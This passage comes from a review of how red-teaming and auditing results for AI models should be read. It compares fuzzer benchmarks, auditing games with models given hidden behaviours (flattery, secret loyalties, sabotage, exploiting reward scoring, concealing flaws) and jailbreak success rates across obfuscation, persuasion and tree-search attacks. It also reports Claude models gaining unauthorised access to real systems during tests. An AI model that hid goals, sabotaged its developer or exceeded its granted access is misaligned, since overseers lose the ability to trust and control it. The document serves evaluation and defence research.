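Red-teamers can also start without a fixed definition of failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) starts with the target's behaviour, has people label examples, and trains a classifier to recognise the failures they identify. An attacker then searches for inputs that cause more of those failures. The paper reports success with little prior knowledge of what failure would look like, but leaves cases with no prior knowledge to future work.

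### Categories of ordinary questions

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, uses a search that generates the categories itself. It looks for types of ordinary question that make a model break its developer's rules. Each category is a plain description, such as a question in Chinese about family roles, that is broad enough to cover questions real users will ask but specific enough to cause violations often.

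To test a category, the researchers have one model write realistic questions that fit it. The target answers them, and another model scores how badly each answer breaks a given rule. The researchers combine these scores into a single score for the category. A filter lowers the score of questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, because a bad answer to those would be less surprising.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. One uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose categories that score highly. The other keeps a pool of the questions that have drawn the worst answers and repeats three steps:

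1. A strong language model describes what the worst questions have in common, which becomes a new category.
2. The program tests questions from random categories and from broader versions of the new one, made by dropping some of its features.
3. It adds the highest-scoring questions to the pool.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, and 12 rules drawn from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. In every setting, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions. The method that used a pool of questions tended to improve faster, especially on small budgets.

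Few people would have thought to list some of these failures. One model, when asked about the future of technology, predicted that AI would rule humanity, and was much more likely to do so if the question was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Another model suggested sexist names for university courses when asked for funny ones for a graduation party. The researchers suspect that models learn accidental links between language, format and content because developers train them on separate collections of examples. If so, each link could be a distinct weakness that a grid of risk categories and attack styles would be unlikely to include.

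The search can invent new categories of question but not new rules, so it would miss harmful behaviour that none of the 12 rules covers. The researchers call the failures surprising relative to their own expectations, but do not compare them with a list of failures from earlier tests.

The advantage over random sampling is speed. Rahn and colleagues designed random sampling to imitate ordinary use, so it would eventually find the same failures, though probably not before release.

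The main comparison tracks the score of the best category found, so it doesn't show which method finds more kinds of failure. A search could do well by finding one very bad category and refining it. Rahn and colleagues report that the questions within each category stay varied, but the search could still be returning to the same few categories.

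## Tests in which the failures are planted beforehand

An evaluator who plants the failures in a target can check every attacker's findings against a known list. This shows which failures each attacker found and which ones they all missed. The evaluator can also test directly whether a stronger attacker finds everything a weaker one does and more, or a partly different set.

An attacker that searches at random rarely finds exactly the same failures twice, so each attacker needs several runs before a miss is good evidence that it can't find a planted failure.

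### Old bugs put back into software

In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 known bugs back into recent versions of seven widely used programs. They added a check beside each bug that records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it meets the conditions for the fault, which they call triggering the bug. They ran seven fuzzers ten times on each program for 24 hours, and again for a week.

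In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together triggered 43 bugs, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. The best two were MOPT-AFL, a modified version of AFL, and honggfuzz, a separate program. The published times for each bug show how much the bugs they triggered overlapped with each other's and with AFL's.

| Stronger fuzzer (bugs) | Weaker fuzzer (bugs) | Found by both | Only by the stronger | Only by the weaker |
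|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPT-AFL (37) | AFL (24) | 24 | 13 | 0 |
| MOPT-AFL (37) | honggfuzz (33) | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| honggfuzz (33) | AFL (24) | 21 | 12 | 3 |

MOPT-AFL found a superset of what its parent found. Honggfuzz beat AFL by nine bugs but still missed three of AFL's.

The time taken to find each bug varied just as much. The times are averages over the ten 24-hour runs, with a failed run counted as 24 hours. "Never" means all ten runs failed.

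| Program with the bug | AFL | MOPT-AFL | honggfuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | 15 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| PHP | 1 minute | 1.4 hours | 9.7 hours |
| OpenSSL | 21.3 hours | 22.6 hours | 21.0 hours |
| Poppler | never | 14 minutes | never |
| libpng | never | never | 57 seconds |

AFL found the fewest bugs of the three but was by far the fastest on the PHP bug. To trigger the libpng bug, a fuzzer has to write a particular four-letter label into an image file. Hazimeh and colleagues think honggfuzz did this quickly because it detects when part of a label is right, as in the "bad!" example.

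Longer runs closed some of the gaps. Given a week, AFL found both the Poppler and the libpng bug at least once. But honggfuzz never found the Poppler bug, and MOPT-AFL never found the libpng bug in ten week-long runs. Those runs lasted more than 60,000 times as long as honggfuzz needed, on average, to find the same bug. MOPT-AFL had therefore found every bug that AFL had after a day, but not after a week.

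The checks also showed that every fuzzer triggered another libpng bug within two minutes on average. Standard tools would have missed it because the bug makes the library return two different values for the same quantity without crashing.

Together, the seven fuzzers missed 75 of the 118 bugs in 24 hours, although some of these may be impossible to trigger. Only 54 of the 118 bugs had a known triggering input, and the fuzzers missed 11 of those.

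Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Magma*, ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated set of 127 bugs. AFL++ triggered 40, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together they triggered 43 different bugs, so AFL++ missed only three that the others triggered, and it shared at least 25 of honggfuzz's 28. This is closer to one fuzzer triggering everything the others did than the honggfuzz comparisons from 2020 were.

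### Bugs inserted by a program

Restoring old bugs by hand is slow, so some benchmarks use a program to insert artificial ones. LAVA-M, a popular example, has 2,265 bugs in four small utilities. An input triggers one of these bugs when a few of its bytes match a fixed value.

On the restored bugs, MOPT-AFL found 37 and AFL++ found 23. The ranking changed when Hazimeh and colleagues ran their seven fuzzers on LAVA-M. Over ten runs, AFL++, which is good at matching fixed values, found 936 bugs, and MOPT-AFL found three. An evaluator who used only LAVA-M would have badly underrated MOPT-AFL.

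*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) compared eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 programs from a bug-finding contest, using more than 80 years of processor time. In one set of 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs. It found 655 with the same search method when given a list of fixed values extracted from each program, because the list supplied values that AFL could not produce on its own.

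The fuzzer Angora found one bug with a more complicated trigger in about 100 seconds, and another fuzzer, QSYM, found it in a little over two hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after about three days. In a 24-hour test, AFL would have appeared unable to find this bug, when it actually could but took more than 2,000 times as long as Angora.

The contest programs also contained 50 publicly reported bugs that their developers had made by accident. No fuzzer found any of these, even in runs that lasted 28 days. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the insertion tools put bugs close to code that ordinary inputs already run, while natural bugs tend to lie further away. Bugs from newer insertion tools were harder to find, but still much easier than the natural ones. A high score on inserted bugs is therefore weak evidence that a fuzzer will find natural ones.

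### AI systems against known vulnerabilities

*SoK* (2026) analyses the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven AI systems, most of which combined language models with fuzzers, searched for 63 planted vulnerabilities. The researchers later tested how many an ordinary fuzzer could find in three runs of up to six hours each, using 16 processor cores. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, for a total of 34.

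Six of the AI systems each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer had missed. Together, they found 22 different ones. Some required input in a complex format or with encoded text, and a language model can work out the rules for such input by reading the code. But 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the contestants also received a list of recent code changes. The fuzzer could not use that list, so part of the AI systems' advantage came from better information.

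The AI systems missed many of the vulnerabilities that the fuzzer found, although a system that includes a fuzzer should find everything the fuzzer finds. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed several systems. Some systems threw away a valid input because the crash appeared only the second time they ran it, and others treated separate bugs as duplicates. The researchers avoided these engineering faults by running the fuzzer under laboratory conditions, but a developer who relied on such a system would still have missed the vulnerabilities. The fuzzer and the AI systems all missed seven of the 63 vulnerabilities.

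*ExploitGym* (2026) comes closest to a superset test of language models. AI agents received known vulnerabilities and tried to turn them into working attacks. Between them, the other models succeeded on 61 targets, and at least one of the two strongest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also succeeded on 57 of these.

The paper suggests that the models use "qualitatively different exploitation strategies", but the four remaining targets are weak evidence for that. If the two strongest models together had a 93% chance of succeeding on each of the 61 targets, they would miss about four by luck. Repeating the runs on those four would help settle the question. The result also concerns exploiting known flaws, not finding new ones.

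A list of known failures can also reveal blind spots that models share. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked for known mistakes in a set of test questions. All five missed an ambiguous definition of a ratio in one question, even when they also saw summaries of how AI agents had tried to answer the questions.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a language model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who do not know what the flaw is try to identify it. The first investigators were people. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit errors in the automatic scoring used to train it, and three of four teams discovered this.

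Later that year, Anthropic built AI agents to do the same job. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, one agent, an open-ended investigator, succeeded in 13% of its attempts at the auditing game. Another, which tries many ways of provoking bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The agents had different tasks, so the figures do not show that the second was better.

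If each run has a 13% chance of giving the correct answer, ten independent runs would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. Someone would still have to pick that answer out from the wrong ones, and repeating runs would help much less if they tended to miss the same failures.

### AuditBench

A game with one flawed model can't show which flaws an investigator tends to miss. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

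The investigator was always Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target and then guessed the hidden behaviour up to ten times, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on each target.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably identified behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion, but often missed those that appear only in particular situations. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs. That tool has a second model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, without the usual chat format.

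Results for individual behaviours show that a tool can uncover some failures but cause the investigator to miss others. Petri, an automated auditing program, uses a list of scenarios to hold long conversations with the target, and the investigator then reads summaries of the conversations.

| Planted behaviour | Added tool | Successes with chat only | Successes with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | Petri summaries | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
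| Withholding information that could lead to harm to animals | Petri summaries | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one model) | Many texts to continue | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Petri lowered the overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, so a developer comparing totals would have dropped it, even though it was the better of these two ways to find models that agree with mistaken users. The losses came partly from distraction. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

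The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On those models, it did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone.

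AuditBench does not show whether a stronger investigator would find everything a weaker one finds and more, because Sheshadri and colleagues used only one investigator model. They released the models and the agent, so another team could run both a stronger investigator and Claude Haiku 4.5 with a much larger budget on the same 56 targets, then compare the results behaviour by behaviour.

### What an investigator has to know

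In some later audits, knowing what to look for mattered more than the method. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party in narrow circumstances. None of five fixed questioning techniques detected the loyalty in any of the trained models, even when the investigator knew the circumstances that activate it. Petri could not reliably distinguish these models from normal ones either.

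When the investigator also knew whom the model favoured, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 70% of Petri's conversations. But one untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so even this evidence was hard to interpret. More attempts by an investigator without that knowledge would probably have helped little.

Flaws that a model does not hide are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent work together to audit five models. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, none of which had been trained to conceal it, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Because they worked as a team, the result does not show what either would have found alone.

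### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A planted flaw may be missing or weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. An investigator that finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find, in which case counting the result as a miss would understate its ability to find flaws.

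Other planted flaws may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The planted concealment also seems shallow. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate the answers that 14 AuditBench models gave to everyday questions. When pressed about their goals, the originals admitted their hidden behaviour 22% of the time on average, while the copies did so 65% of the time at the stage of training when they admitted it most often. Prasanna and colleagues add that no existing test model reliably recognises an audit and behaves well because of it. A stronger investigator might be most useful against such a model, but current planted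 tests cannot measure this.

The list of planted flaws may not include every flaw a model has. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted and found that some models kept writing after finishing a reply and invented the user's next message. A mistake in the training data caused this, and the researchers corrected it before repeating their experiments. Under the benchmark's scoring, an investigator that reported only this real failure would have counted as unsuccessful.

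## What a clean result from a weaker attacker supports

Outside such experiments, developers have no list of planted flaws to check an attacker's findings against. They may have only a count of failed attempts, and there is a limit to what they can conclude from it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when

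p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 attempts without a success, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the attack success rate per attempt is below 0.1%.

Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, an adversary who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an adversary making N attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer needs about 58N clean attempts, or 58,000 for an adversary who makes 1,000.

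The bound is often looser than it looks. Messages in one adaptive session build on each other, so 3,000 messages in 100 sessions are closer to 100 independent attempts, which gives a bound of 3%. If the judge catches only half of the true failures, the bound doubles. The bound also applies only to the average success rate across all the requests tested. If a developer tries each of 100 requests 30 times and no attempt succeeds, they can say only that each request's success rate is probably below about 10%.

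The biggest limitation is that p depends on how the attacker chooses its attempts. Another attacker makes different attempts, so its success rate may be far higher. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program sent 569,000 queries to one version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got full answers to every test question. If those queries had been independent, each would probably have had less than a 1 in 190,000 chance of finding one. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't say how many queries they used, so they may have searched differently or just for longer.

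### GPT-5.6 under different attackers

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues then tested how well GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injection, and the results varied widely depending on the attacks.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from a 2025 contest, replayed unchanged | None succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same setting | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
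| Strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios kept out of training | The model resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |

A developer who ran only the first test would have reported perfect resistance. But the contestants wrote their attacks for earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6, while GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.6 and adjust them. The first test therefore doesn't show that people would fail against GPT-5.6 today.

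The third row comes from deliberately hard tests. Wallace and colleagues ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked against another target, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training some collections of tasks and all agentic coding, in which the model works with files and other software tools. Ambiguous rules and scoring errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests. Ordinary attackers would probably succeed less often than these scores suggest.

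The figure of under 4% could overstate or understate the risk from real attacks. The test left out the extra protections around OpenAI's products, which would make real attacks harder. But GPT-5.6 had been trained against GPT-Red's attacks. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, a target trained against one attacker failed much more often on published jailbreaks in another style, so an equally strong attacker using different methods might succeed more often than GPT-Red. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content, so its failure to break a model in those areas would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

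### Four types of attack on Claude models

A study of Anthropic's models used the same requests for several types of attack, so its results are easier to compare. The original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), appeared in June. Franco's revision, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and a stricter panel of judges.

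The attackers were open-weight models without safety training, so they would not refuse to attack. They tried to get the target to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Fixed obfuscation disguised each request in six standard ways, such as encoding it. Persuasion rewrote the request once, without feedback from the target. Refinement rewrote it repeatedly in response to refusals. Tree search tried several rewrites at once and continued from the most promising ones. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, all from different companies, agreed that the reply was harmful.

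| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Refinement (partial coverage) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

These success rates are per attempt, where each of the six disguises counts as one attempt and so does a whole tree search. Refinement and tree search, the two adaptive methods, produced 76% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5.

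In one category, criminal and economic harm, fixed obfuscation failed against Fable 5 in all of about 6,100 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 0.05%. Tree search succeeded on 30 of the roughly 1,020 requests in the same category, or 2.9%, about 60 times that bound.

Part of that difference arises because, with the study's settings, a tree search could send about two dozen prompts, while each obfuscation attempt sent one. But even if every search had sent all two dozen, about 0.12% of the prompts would have succeeded, still more than twice the bound. Across all categories, about half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 came in the first of its three rounds, so it often didn't need a long search.

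Franco's explanation is that the successful attacks change the apparent purpose of a request, while obfuscation changes only its form. If so, the two types of attack exploit different weaknesses, and trying additional encoded requests would have done little to expose the one that tree search found. The study does not test this by fixing one weakness and repeating the attacks.

The measured success rate also depended on the choice of judges. In the original version, the strongest attack broke Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of requests, compared with 8.5% in the revision. The original panel had three judges and required a majority, but one judge approved 99% to 100% of the apparent successes it reviewed, so an attack usually needed only one more vote. Neither panel could catch successes that the automatic scorer had missed, because the judges reviewed only the replies it had flagged.

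### If stronger attackers are only faster

If a stronger attacker is only faster, a developer can estimate its results by working out what the weaker attacker would achieve with a larger budget. A method called SABER, from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, makes this kind of forecast using the power law described earlier:

1. The attacker tries each request n times, and a judge marks every attempt.
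2. A program estimates how the chance of success varies from request to request, assuming that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1.
3. The fitted curve gives a number α, which is small if many requests have a chance close to zero.
4. The program predicts the share of requests broken after a larger number of attempts, N.

The main version of the formula is

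share broken after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attacker breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts each, and α is 0.4. The predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If a stronger attacker were exactly ten times faster on every request, it would break about 84% within 100 attempts.

The researchers tested SABER with three attackers, two targets and two judges, using 159 harmful requests. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the results of 1,000. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about 6 at worst. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true chance of success equals the rate observed so far, was off by 12.04 points on average.

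The simpler method does badly because it treats a request that has survived 100 attempts as unbreakable. By the 3/n bound, its success rate could still be nearly 3% per attempt, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it. SABER instead uses the results on other requests to estimate how many of the surviving requests are only moderately resistant.

SABER can't extrapolate from a completely clean result. If no attempt succeeds on any request, the best fit is a zero chance of success on every request, so the forecast stays at zero for any budget. In the researchers' tests, every attacker eventually broke more than 70% of the requests, so the tests show little about targets that almost never fail. They also used at most 1,000 attempts per request.

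A forecast applies only to the attacker, target and judge that produced the data. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker trained to add disruptive text to requests did better on the first attempt than a program that randomly changed letters and capitalisation. The random program had overtaken it by 15 attempts per request, and after 1,000 had broken 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker, by one judge's count. At least 17% of all requests were therefore broken by the random program but not by the trained attacker.

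A developer with data from two attackers can check whether one is only faster. If attacker B is c times faster than attacker A on every request, B's result after N attempts should match A's after cN. SABER's formula would then give two parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic scales for both the number of attempts and the share of requests still unbroken. If the lines cross, as they would for the two attackers above, the attackers differ in more than speed. Even if the lines are parallel, the attackers could still be exploiting different weaknesses, because the graph only shows how many requests remain unbroken.

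### If stronger attackers have greater reach

Like the Good-Turing estimate, a forecast from a weaker attacker's data can't include failures that the attacker has no chance of finding. A developer therefore needs outside evidence about what stronger attackers can do.

Franco's results suggest that multiplying a weak attacker's success rate on a new target by the strong-to-weak ratio from an older target would not reliably predict the strong attacker's success rate. Tree search succeeded 2.8 times as often as persuasion against Opus 4.8, 12 times as often against Fable 5, and only 1.15 times as often against Fable 5.1. Applying the Opus 4.8 ratio to persuasion's success rate against Fable 5 would have given an estimate of 1.2% for tree search, but the actual rate was 5.0%.

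The error would have been worse in some categories. On 747 child-safety requests, persuasion succeeded once against Fable 5 and tree search succeeded 76 times. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded about 6 times as often as persuasion in the same category, so the forecast for Fable 5 would have been about six tree-search successes.

A ratio from an older target also can't account for weaknesses that appear only in the new one. Training may have blocked the attacks a weak attacker uses but not others, in which case the weak attacker's results would greatly overstate the improvement in the target's security.

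### When a weaker attacker is enough

A developer may not need the strongest available attacker if real adversaries are weaker. For a chatbot whose users mostly copy jailbreaks from the internet, a test with published attacks and some simple variations may cover most of the risk. A developer can also tolerate more uncertainty about less harmful failures, such as rude replies, than about help with biological weapons.

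However, real adversaries can be stronger than a fixed test. Anthropic's improved classifiers for hidden reasoning stopped almost every replayed attack, but some real attempts on Opus 5 still succeeded, as 智东西 reported. The two results don't measure exactly the same thing, but they are a reason to check real use before assuming that adversaries are weak.

Adversaries also have more time. Anthropic expects them to spend weeks or months looking for weaknesses after a release, while the developer may have only hours or days to test beforehand. Adversaries' tools also improve after the release. Franco's study had two rounds a few months apart, and Franco replaced the attacker between them because the open-weight model used in the first round was no longer the strongest available. An attacker that matches likely adversaries at release may be weaker than they are six months later.

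Weaker attackers are still worth running alongside stronger ones, because they sometimes find failures that the stronger ones miss. In the category of criminal and economic harm, persuasion broke 160 requests against Fable 5.1 and tree search broke 115. A single rewrite therefore broke at least 45 requests that a full search did not. Some of the 45 may be due to chance, since a second tree search would probably break a somewhat different set. Anthropic's bounty participants also used 18 strategies that did not appear in the sample of Anvil's attacks.

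A limited test can also be enough to compare versions of a defence. Anthropic built a set of 79 Anvil sessions, each starting with a task and a strategy that worked before. The set takes about three hours to run instead of a day, and ranks the versions in the same order as the full test. A developer can use it to choose between two classifiers without assuming it covers everything an adversary might try.

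A weak attacker's success is easier to interpret than its failure. If a small open model breaks a target with one rewrite, the developer knows that the weakness exists and that an adversary needs little skill or money to exploit it.

### Attackers blocked by their own safeguards

Even evaluators who want a strong attacker may not be able to use one, because the best models have safeguards that may treat red-teaming as a real attack. In one test, safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions, usually at the first request, 智东西 reports. Anthropic can turn these safeguards off, but outsiders using the public model can't.

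Blocked sessions make a clean result much less informative. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 sessions and none succeeds. The 3/n bound would be 0.3% if every session had tested the target. If the attacker's safeguards blocked 97% of them, only 30 tested the target, and the bound is about 10%. Running 33 times as many sessions would restore the sample size, but the sample would still be biased, because the safeguards probably block the sessions that appear most dangerous. The test would therefore provide the least evidence about the most dangerous subjects.

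Some researchers avoid those subjects altogether. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had a public OpenAI model improve the safety of a smaller model whose safety training had been removed. They left biology and medicine out of their tests to avoid triggering safeguards, so their results don't show how well the method works there.

Outsiders can instead use open-weight models with the safety training removed, as Franco did. These attackers never refuse but are usually less capable than the latest closed models. Panfilov and colleagues found that success falls sharply when the target is more capable than the attacker, so an outsider with a small open model may get a clean result against almost any frontier target. Franco's attackers, with only 27 to 32 billion parameters, still succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests with tree search, so outside tests like these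 can find real problems, but they are much less useful for showing that none remain.

Special access is another solution. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave several early versions of its classifiers to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their red-teamers found vulnerabilities before and after release. Few outside evaluators have this kind of access.

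Companies have reasons to limit access to models without safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cybersecurity safeguards, and that a mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

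A developer could reduce this risk by running the unprotected attacker on its own secure systems and letting the outside evaluator choose the targets, goals and judges and read the full records. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer had supplied its best attacker, but could check by planting a few failures for it to find. Without such an arrangement, outsiders can confirm that a target has weaknesses but have little basis for confirming a developer's claim that it has few.

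### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers can't judge a clean result without knowing who or what attacked the target. An evaluation should name the attacking model and its version, and say whether it had special training, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the target had trained against it. In Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, persuasion's success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, but the two rounds used different attackers, so the rise may not reflect a difference between the targets.

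Franco discloses this and argues that a better attacker probably doesn't explain the whole increase, partly because tree search became less successful on child safety requests. That decline is reasonable evidence that the target changed. But a newer attacker might be much better at writing a persuasive message and only slightly better at tree search, where feedback can make up for a poor first attempt. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the increase comes from the attacker.

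The report should also describe the attacker's access to the target, including whether it could see classifier scores and whether the usual protections were in place. It should give the share of attempts that received any reply. Across persuasion and tree search, Fable 5 replied to only 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5's advantage against tree search came almost entirely from not replying. This does protect users, but an adversary who found a way to get more replies might succeed much more often than the headline rate.

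Evaluators need to report their budgets in enough detail for readers to compare them with an adversary's. Attempts, messages, computing costs and working hours can all matter. In one set of difficult hacking tasks, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task on average, so an evaluator who stopped at 1,000 might have called many of the tasks safe.

Evaluators should publish raw counts as well as rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for an older defence and two in 226,000 for a newer one. The newer defence's rate is less than half the older one's, but the counts are small. If the two defences were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about a quarter of the time.

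Evaluators have no agreed way to report how serious each success was. Anthropic has proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks and asked for criticism of it. Until evaluators share a standard, they should at least publish their scoring rules and show how the results change with a stricter or more lenient judge. In Franco's study, the combined success rate of persuasion and tree search against Fable 5 was 4.5% if one judge's vote was enough and 0.8% if all five had to agree.

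A discovery curve shows how many different failures an attacker had found at each point in the test. If the curve was still rising when the budget ran out, more attempts would probably have found more. After a clean result the curve is flat at zero, which could mean that the target is secure or that the attacker is useless. To tell which, the evaluator can run the same attacker on a target with known weaknesses. In OpenAI's results, for example, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2%, so GPT-5.6's high score did not come from weak attacks.

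An evaluation with several attackers should report which failures each one found. Totals rarely show how many failures the attackers have in common. A reader can work out from Franco's published counts only that persuasion succeeded on between 45 and 160 requests where tree search failed. A table of request numbers showing which attackers succeeded on each would give the exact figure without revealing any of the attacks. If the evaluator also groups the successes by underlying weakness, readers can see whether the weaker attacker missed whole kinds of failure or only more examples of kinds it had found.
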